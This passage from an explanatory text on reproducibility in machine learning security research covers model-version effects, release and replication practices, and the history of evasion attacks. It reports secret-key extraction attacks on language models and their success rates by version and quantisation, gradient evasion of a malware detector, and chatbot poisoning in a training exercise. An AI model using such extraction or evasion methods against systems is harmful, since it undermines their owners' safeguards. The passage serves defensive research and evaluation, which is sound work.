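The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It was present throughout 53 of the 72 papers and in part of another nine, and none of these 62 mentioned it. The standard was strict, since a single missing detail was enough, so the finding that every paper had at least one pitfall does not mean that every paper's conclusions are wrong. Some other judgements were less certain. Test data had leaked into training in 20 papers and was rated "likely" to have leaked in another 27, but the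 reviewers' initial agreement on this pitfall was low.

To see how much the model version matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful posts. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4.

| Model version | Accuracy | Precision | Share of hateful posts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
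| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

The later versions applied a stricter definition of hate. The models also ran with a setting that makes their answers partly random. This may explain some of the variation, but probably not a halving of the share of hateful posts found.

A second experiment gave each model a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. For models that anyone can download, the result also depended on quantisation, the storing of each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. In the copies distributed through the software Ollama, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama revealed the key in 18.2% of attempts without quantisation and 69.5% with 2 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the Ollama copy revealed it in 15.5% of attempts and a copy from another distributor,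 TheBloke, in 58.2%. Fewer bits did not always make a model easier to attack, as Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 was more resistant than the original.

Evertz and colleagues also measured how leaked test data affects a model's score. They trained a small model to recognise vulnerable code in three public datasets. Adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of vulnerable functions found, by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose almost linearly as they added more.

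They then looked for this kind of leakage in seven existing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from one of the datasets, and no model completed any of them correctly. They call this strong evidence that the models had not trained on the data. This overstates the result, because Hayes and colleagues found that a model can train on a text without being able to recite it.

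### Models that change without notice

A company can update the model behind an online service without changing the model's name, so a test's result may depend on when it was run. Suppose a team attacks a chatbot without a defence in March and with one in April, and the attack's success rate falls from 16% to 5%. An update between the tests could explain the whole drop, since success rates on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed by about that much with no change of defence.

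A team can guard against this by alternating between the two conditions, so that any update affects both. It can also repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the study. A clear change in the answers would reveal an update, although a small update might go unnoticed.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact model version, the date, and whether they used the API or the website, because the website may add hidden instructions or filters. The team should also save every prompt and answer. Others can then check how the team scored the answers even after the company withdraws the model, but they can no longer check whether the model would give the same answers again, so the paper should limit its claim to that version on those dates. If the team also runs the experiment on a downloadable model, later researchers can repeat that part, but a result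 on one model does not show how the other would behave.

### What to release

The hospital can make its result much easier to check by planning the release before it starts the experiments. The release should contain the following, unless there is a good reason to hold something back:

| Item | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| Software versions, preferably in a container that holds the whole environment | Run the code after packages have changed |
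| The exact model: version or commit number, bits per parameter, and date and means of access | Test the same model |
| A list of the records used for training, tuning and testing | Avoid a different split or a leak between the sets |
| Random seeds, and results for several of them | Repeat one run and see how much runs vary |
| The attack's library, version and settings, or the prompts and the judge for a language model | Run the same attack |
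| The outcome of every attack on every example | Recalculate the figures without running anything |
| Trained models and the adversarial examples found | Check each success directly, or try a stronger attack |
| One command for each table and figure, with the expected output | Find the code behind each claim |
| The hardware, time and money each command needs | Decide what they can afford to repeat |
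| A licence | Use and adapt the code legally |

A list of results for each example is particularly useful and takes up little space. With one, a reader could have calculated all three figures that different teams reported for the hospital's vague evasion claim. A later researcher can also add a new attack and use the list to count the images that survive every attack so far.

Fixing a random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it does not make the result more reliable. If a hospital trains a model with ten different seeds and publishes only the best result, others can reproduce that figure exactly and still be misled about how well the method usually performs.

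Many researchers skip even the simple steps. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) checked the code repositories linked from papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. About 95% had a file introducing the project, but the two usual files for listing required software appeared in a combined 39.2%. Only about half had a licence. Under the terms of GitHub, which hosts the code, others can view and copy an unlicensed project on the site but not use it in other ways. The researchers looked only at file names, so their survey cannot show how many repositories work.

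They also give the case against stricter rules. Testing neural networks is slow and expensive, and groups that skip it publish sooner. Demanding too much could lead some authors to release nothing. This is a fair objection to requiring full automated tests for every paper, but listing the installed software takes only a single command. Before submitting, the hospital should also ask someone outside the project to follow the instructions on a clean computer, since the people who wrote the code rarely notice what they left out.

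### Repeating a result

The person repeating the work should decide in advance which claim to test, how much time to spend and how close the result must be to the original. Someone who sets the tolerance after seeing the result can make almost any difference look acceptable or alarming.

The tolerance should depend on what changes between the two runs. Suppose the hospital trained its classifier with five seeds and measured robust accuracies of 38%, 41%, 40%, 43% and 38% on 1,000 X-rays. The average is 40% and the standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points.

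| What the second team does | What may differ | Reasonable tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates the figure from the released outcomes | Nothing | None |
| Runs a released model on the released adversarial examples | Rounding on different hardware | A few X-rays at most |
| Runs the attack again on a released model | The attack's random starting points | The spread over several attack runs |
| Tests a released model on 1,000 new X-rays from the same source | The sample of X-rays | About 4.3 points |
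| Trains a new model with a new seed and uses the same X-rays | The model | About 6.4 points |

The last two figures are 95% ranges. The 6.4-point figure is so large because five runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary with the seed. A flat tolerance of 5% of the claimed value would allow only 2 points here, and would reject more than a third of new training runs even if nothing was wrong. Flat tolerances are also unsuitable for rare events. If a membership attack wrongly labels 20 non-members as members, 5% of that count is one, but chance alone typically shifts such a count by four or five.

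If the result falls outside the tolerance, the team can find the cause by going through the experiment in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Recalculate the published figure from the released outcomes. A mismatch here points to the way the authors counted.
2. Run the released model on the unaltered test data. If clean accuracy is wrong, the likely causes are a different version of the data, different image processing or mixed-up labels.
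3. Run the model on the released adversarial examples. If they no longer work, something may have altered them, for example by rounding the pixel values when saving them.
4. Run the attack again. If only this stage differs, compare the library versions and settings.
5. Train the model again with the same data and seed. If everything else matched, the difference lies in the training.

Suppose the second team measures 52% robust accuracy instead of 40%, and the first three stages match. The released adversarial examples still fool the model, so its robust accuracy cannot be above 40%, and the team's attack must have missed some adversarial examples. The team might then find that a newer version of the attack library uses one random start by default instead of ten. A new attack that lowered robust accuracy to 30% would improve on the hospital's upper bound and would not be a failed reproduction.

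If the stages do not reveal the cause, the team should ask the authors. It should report whether the code failed to run, gave different results or gave matching results, and how much time the team spent. If the results match, the team can look for flaws that a rerun would repeat, for instance by trying a simple baseline or checking for test records in the training data.

The team should also run unfamiliar code in a container or on a separate machine. One artifact in the 2025 study by Olszewski and colleagues switched off a computer's memory protection and left it off, and its instructions did not mention this.

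### The cost of reruns

The 2023 study took more than eight person-years and over 10,000 hours of computing. Even well-prepared experiments differ greatly in how long they take. Evertz and colleagues estimate that each of theirs needs about ten minutes of a person's time, but the computing time ranges from five minutes for counting function lengths to five days for the leakage experiment on graphics processors. They also released smaller versions of the longest experiments. These show that the code works and that the results move in the expected direction, but they do not reproduce the published figures.

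Some experiments are too large for almost anyone to repeat, such as one by Hayes and colleagues that used more than 4,000 reference models. If researchers release the scores that each model gave to each record, others can at least check the analysis and try new thresholds. They still have to trust that the training went as described, but they could retrain a few randomly chosen models and compare the scores.

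Old artifacts also need maintenance, and research groups often lose the people and funding for it when a project ends. Olszewski and colleagues therefore recommend putting effort into making future artifacts work rather than spending much of it on reviving the ones that failed in their study.

### Reasons to withhold something

The hospital can't simply publish its patients' X-rays. Releasing the classifier is also a problem, because the hospital's membership threat model assumed that outsiders do not know the parameters, and a release would give them to everyone. Even the results for each example could do harm, because in the membership experiment they reveal who was in the training data. The shadow models carry the same risk if the hospital trained them on real patients' data.

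The hospital could instead repeat the whole experiment on a public collection of chest X-rays and release everything from that repeat. Others could then check the code and the method, but not the figures for the hospital's own patients. To have those figures checked, the hospital could invite an outside team to work on its computers, or run code that others send and return only summary results. For two papers in the recheck of USENIX badges, only the committee had seen the sensitive user data. This gives readers some assurance, but they have to rely on the committee's judgement.

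Researchers who attack a product may have to wait until its owner fixes the weakness before releasing working code, and companies may withhold material to protect commercial secrets. In either case, researchers should state in the paper what is missing, why, and which claims outsiders therefore cannot check.

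## How machine learning and security researchers work together

The hospital's tests combine methods from two research communities. Machine learning researchers contributed the gradient-based optimisation used in attacks, shared test collections, and statistics about average performance. Security researchers contributed the practices of stating an attacker's goals and powers, planning for the worst case, reporting flaws privately before publication, and having committees try to run released code. For years the two communities studied attacks on machine learning systems separately, and each made mistakes that the other could have prevented.

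### Separate beginnings

Biggio and Roli (2017), in the survey *Wild Patterns*, trace security research on machine learning back to spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter. Suppose a filter adds 2.0 for the word "prize", adds 1.5 for "free", subtracts 1.0 for "meeting", and blocks any message that scores 2.5 or more. A message offering a free prize scores 3.5 and is blocked. If the spammer misspells "prize", the score falls to 1.5 and the message gets through. Adding "meeting" and another word with the same weight also lowers the score to 1.5. Changing the words with the largest weights first keeps the message readable, because fewer changes are needed.

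Before 2010, researchers had proposed spreading the weights more evenly across words as a defence. If the score of 3.5 came from seven words worth 0.5 each, the spammer would have to misspell three of them. Early work also considered how much effort an attack took. Papernot notes that most later work dropped this question, probably because researchers had turned to images, which anyone can alter almost instantly.

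In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images to get past filters. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning was suitable where somebody had a reason to mislead it. They distinguished attacks on training, now called "poisoning", from attacks on the finished model, now called "evasion". The security conference ACM CCS has hosted a yearly workshop on the subject, AISec, since 2008. The machine learning conference ICML held its first workshop on learning, security and privacy in 2014 and had not held another by late 2016, according to *SoK: Applying Machine Learning in Security* (2016).

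Machine learning and security researchers both found gradient attacks in 2013. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how someone could evade a malware detector, and they published attacks on support vector machines and neural networks that September. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the object or its background to change noticeably. Their paper appeared online in December.

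These different aims led to different attacks. Finding the smallest change that fools a model is useful for studying how sensitive the model is, but it leaves the input just across the decision boundary. An attacker has no reason to stop there, and Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should change the input as much as permitted to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Such an input is also more likely to fool a second model whose boundary is slightly different.

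Biggio and Roli complain that deep learning researchers rediscovered much that security researchers already knew, including attacks that use a substitute model. Biggio and Roli did some of the earlier work themselves, so they have an interest in this claim. But Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, also found that recent papers on neural networks seemed unaware of the earlier research and overlooked threat modelling.

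### A malware detector that looked safe

A case from 2013 shows what can happen when a security evaluation lacks optimisation. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive evasion they could think of. It succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, or 1 in 4,000. Their detector scored each file by its similarity to training files:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ · exp(−g · ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + c.

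Here xᵢ is a training file, g controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and c is a constant. The weight wᵢ is positive for malicious files and negative for harmless ones. Šrndić and Laskov suggested that the detector was robust because this transformation is hard to invert.

Their attack suited linear classifiers, in which each feature has a fixed weight. In this detector, the same change can raise the score of one file and lower the score of another. But an attacker does not need to invert the formula, because it has a gradient:

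−2g · Σ wᵢ · (x − xᵢ) · exp(−g · ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Stepping against this gradient moves the file away from malicious training files and towards harmless ones. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step and makes only changes that keep the file working, for example by adding content without removing any. Biggio and colleagues used this method to evade detectors of the same type. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable after all.

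Security researchers have also borrowed methods from machine learning without checking whether the methods' assumptions hold. Biggio, Carlini and colleagues give an example in *Security of Machine Learning*, their report on a 2022 seminar for both communities. Many security studies used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. The method assumes that all the data come from the same source, but malware changes over time. A detector tested on files from 2015 may have trained on files from 2017, which would be impossible in real use. When Pierazzi and colleagues split Android apps by date instead, the accuracy of leading detectors fell quickly over time.

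### Shared code, guides and re-tests

Machine learning researchers developed shared benchmarks and software that addressed a problem security researchers had already noticed. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), researchers often had to start their evaluations from scratch for each new application, which made the results hard to compare. The public software libraries CleverHans and Foolbox gave researchers ready-made attacks that they could run on many models.

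Shared code does not ensure correct tests. Papernot, who helped develop CleverHans, reports that without a simple and clear way to represent a model's predictions, people often implemented attacks incorrectly, with some errors being numerical. AttackBench later found that attacks with the same name differed greatly between libraries. A fault in a popular library can also affect many papers, so agreement between those papers would be weak evidence that their results are correct.

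Common benchmarks can also lead reviewers to scrutinize data less. At the 2022 seminar, Apruzzese argued that reviewers trust familiar datasets, even flawed ones, and are harder on unfamiliar ones. His example was one of his own papers, which by his account leading security conferences had rejected four times, partly for missing details about its data. He said the details were in the appendix, which apparently no reviewer had read.

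Evaluation guides have had a mixed effect. Carlini and colleagues published their guide in 2019, and by 2020 researchers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. However, the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested still failed. Cinà and Pintor told the seminar that researchers lacked automatic tools for testing and debugging attacks, which made the published advice hard to apply consistently.

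The re-tests are the best evidence that cooperation can correct errors. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues read thirteen defence papers for possible weaknesses and then studied the source code, which they could download or obtain on request in every case. They described their attacks in the order they tried them, so that readers could learn how to find such flaws. They judged only whether the original evaluations were adequate, and accepted that some of the techniques might still improve robustness.

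### A joint conference

Researchers met at workshops before there was a joint conference. In 2018, the organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, including Papernot and Tramèr, argued that learning algorithms were vulnerable partly because their designers had assumed a harmless environment. Two years later, the organisers of ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* complained that much research addressed mathematically convenient problems that were hard to relate to real threats. They invited experts in machine learning, computer security, privacy and ethics, and offered to consider unusual ideas even if they did not yet perform as well as known techniques.

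The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023. Papernot (2022) wrote in its call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that the conference would help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community", in response to the fragmentation he and his colleagues had described in 2016. The 2024 meeting published 34 papers and had a competition track on open problems, according to *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* by Wyllie (2024), a student of Papernot's. Papernot told her that a community which had begun at workshops and other fields' conferences now had "its own home". The fourth meeting took place in Munich on 23–25 March 2026, as announced in SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

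The conference has lasted, but it is harder to show that it has improved research. One encouraging sign is that it publishes criticism of the field's methods, including surveys of flawed evaluations in black-box attacks and in membership inference on language models. A stronger test would compare how often re-testing confirms the results of its papers and of similar papers published elsewhere.

Competitions can reward people directly for checking a defence. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image that was clearly one or the other. Each week the organisers would publish the submissions and ask people to confirm that the images were valid, and the defenders could appeal. The first team to break a defence would win a small prize, shared if several teams succeeded in the same week. These rules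 reward a successful attack even if it is too simple for a research paper, but they don't reward a thorough attack that fails, which would also tell researchers something useful about the defence.

### Who gets credit for checking

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards attacks more than defences. A new attack need only work once, perhaps on one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attackers without losing accuracy or speed. Later work may also break the defence, while the discovery of a vulnerability keeps its prestige even after the attack is out of date.

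To measure the imbalance, Zhang classified papers cited by 16 surveys and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. The ratio varied widely between conferences:

| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE S&P 3.00, NDSS 2.33, ACM CCS 1.95 |
| General machine learning and AI | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00, ICCV 10.00, CVPR 4.64 |

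The totals depend heavily on the choice of surveys. The 16 surveys list 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, counting a paper once for each survey that cites it. Removing one survey of black-box attacks would lower these figures to 615 and 558. The count also does not separate new attacks from re-tests of published defences, so a high ratio of attack to defence papers could mean either that a conference neglects defences or that it checks them thoroughly. Zhang accepts that some areas may need more attack research, and that in others the main obstacle is getting existing defences into use. The paper leaves open which incentives would help.

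Researchers have more incentive to publish a re-test that breaks a defence than one that doesn't, because a break is a more interesting result. Suppose they re-test 20 defences and break ten. If they publish nine of the ten breaks but only two of the ten re-tests in which the defence survived, 82% of published re-tests will report a broken defence, although half of the defences survived. Conferences could reduce this bias by accepting re-tests based on their plans, before anyone knows the results.

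Rising computing costs also limit who can check results. When an attack needs hundreds of shadow models, only well-funded groups can check it unless the original researchers release their intermediate results.

There is little direct evidence of how many research groups have been excluded by costs. In *Takeaways from SatML 2024* (2024), an employee of Robust Intelligence, a security company that sponsored the conference, wrote that fewer than five of the conference's 34 papers directly concerned the dangers of large language models. After talking to participants, the employee concluded that many groups lacked the resources for fundamental research on the subject. The conversations were informal, and the company was promoting its own work in this area. There may also have been few such papers because academics had only recently turned to these models.

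### The gap with practice

Cooperation between researchers has limited value if the people who build systems don't use the results. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 study and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure learned systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as the inspiration for its survey of 12 professionals.

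Five of the 12 professionals recruited by Kakkad and colleagues had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. Seven said they kept up with new threats, mostly through social media and other online sources, and one reads SaTML papers. The participants wanted companies to train engineers, hire security experts and filter training data. They came from a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, so their answers may not be typical of the industry.

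The study's main statistical claim is that people with a background in security worry more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning makes no such difference. The evidence for this is very weak. Kakkad and colleagues measured concern by asking whether machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem, which is a different question. They also ran six tests and treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. A standard correction lowers that threshold to about 0.008. Only the result for privacy education (p = 0.001) meets it, while those for security education (p = 0.035) and security experience (p = 0.017) do not.

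Their second study involved 15 students in capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which players exploit a system to find a hidden string. Nine had previously learned about web attacks from such exercises, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. Students had 15 minutes for each challenge. Twelve solved an introductory one about training a text classifier, but none solved the harder one, which involved poisoning a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified orders for a particular cookie. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security. The study had no comparison group and recruited security enthusiasts, so it cannot show that such exercises teach better than a lecture.

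Larger studies also find a gap in understanding. At the 2022 seminar, Grosse described interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. Participants often confused attacks on a model with attacks on the system around it, such as bypassing its access controls. A third of those interviewed were concerned about attacks on machine learning. Some participants reported real cases of poisoning or evasion, although neither seemed common.

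### Closed models and flaw reports

Outside researchers can test a closed model only as far as its owner allows. Ordinary customers have only black-box access and usually cannot tell which filter blocked an attack. A company can give selected researchers more access, but they may need the company's permission to publish, and other teams cannot repeat their tests.

Companies also have little reason to describe their defences. Zhang cites a survey of model extraction by Nayan and colleagues, who knew of no industry defences against several kinds of attack. Such defences may exist and work well, but outsiders cannot learn from or check them if companies keep them secret.

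Computer security has an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. A report can work well when the fault is in ordinary code, such as the noise calculation in Backpropagation Clipping.

A flaw in what a model has learned is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug. Suppose an outside researcher tells a hospital that a faint pattern in the corner of an X-ray makes its classifier output "pneumonia". The hospital could block that pattern within a day, but a slightly different one might still work, so the researcher has to check the fix by searching for new attacks on the updated model. The same pattern may also work on other hospitals' classifiers. The researcher may then have to warn several owners before publishing, and they may need different amounts of time to respond.

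### The case for staying separate

Closer cooperation also has a drawback, because people who share methods and assumptions can make the same mistakes. The discoveries of 2013 are good evidence for keeping the two fields somewhat separate. Two groups with different questions found that they could use gradients to mislead very different models, which made it less likely that the effect came from one group's data or code. Separate communities also give researchers a choice of reviewers. If security reviewers prefer attacks, a machine learning conference may still accept a good defence.

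A few people do much of the work of checking the field's claims. Carlini, for example, co-wrote the 2019 evaluation guide, two major re-tests of image defences, the paper that introduced the likelihood ratio attack, and the 2025 re-test of language-model defences. He also helped organise the 2022 seminar. This overlap spreads expertise quickly, but it also means that fewer independent groups have checked the field's claims than the number of papers suggests.

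Independent researchers can still use each other's work. Šrndić and Laskov would have learned more from a gradient attack than from another evasion method designed for linear classifiers. Teams can agree on the threat model and which figures to report, but choose their attacks separately. At the hospital, the classifier's developers and the security staff could write the threat model together, then design their attacks without seeing each other's plans. They should compare the results X-ray by X-ray, because an image that only one team altered successfully shows what the other team's attack missed.
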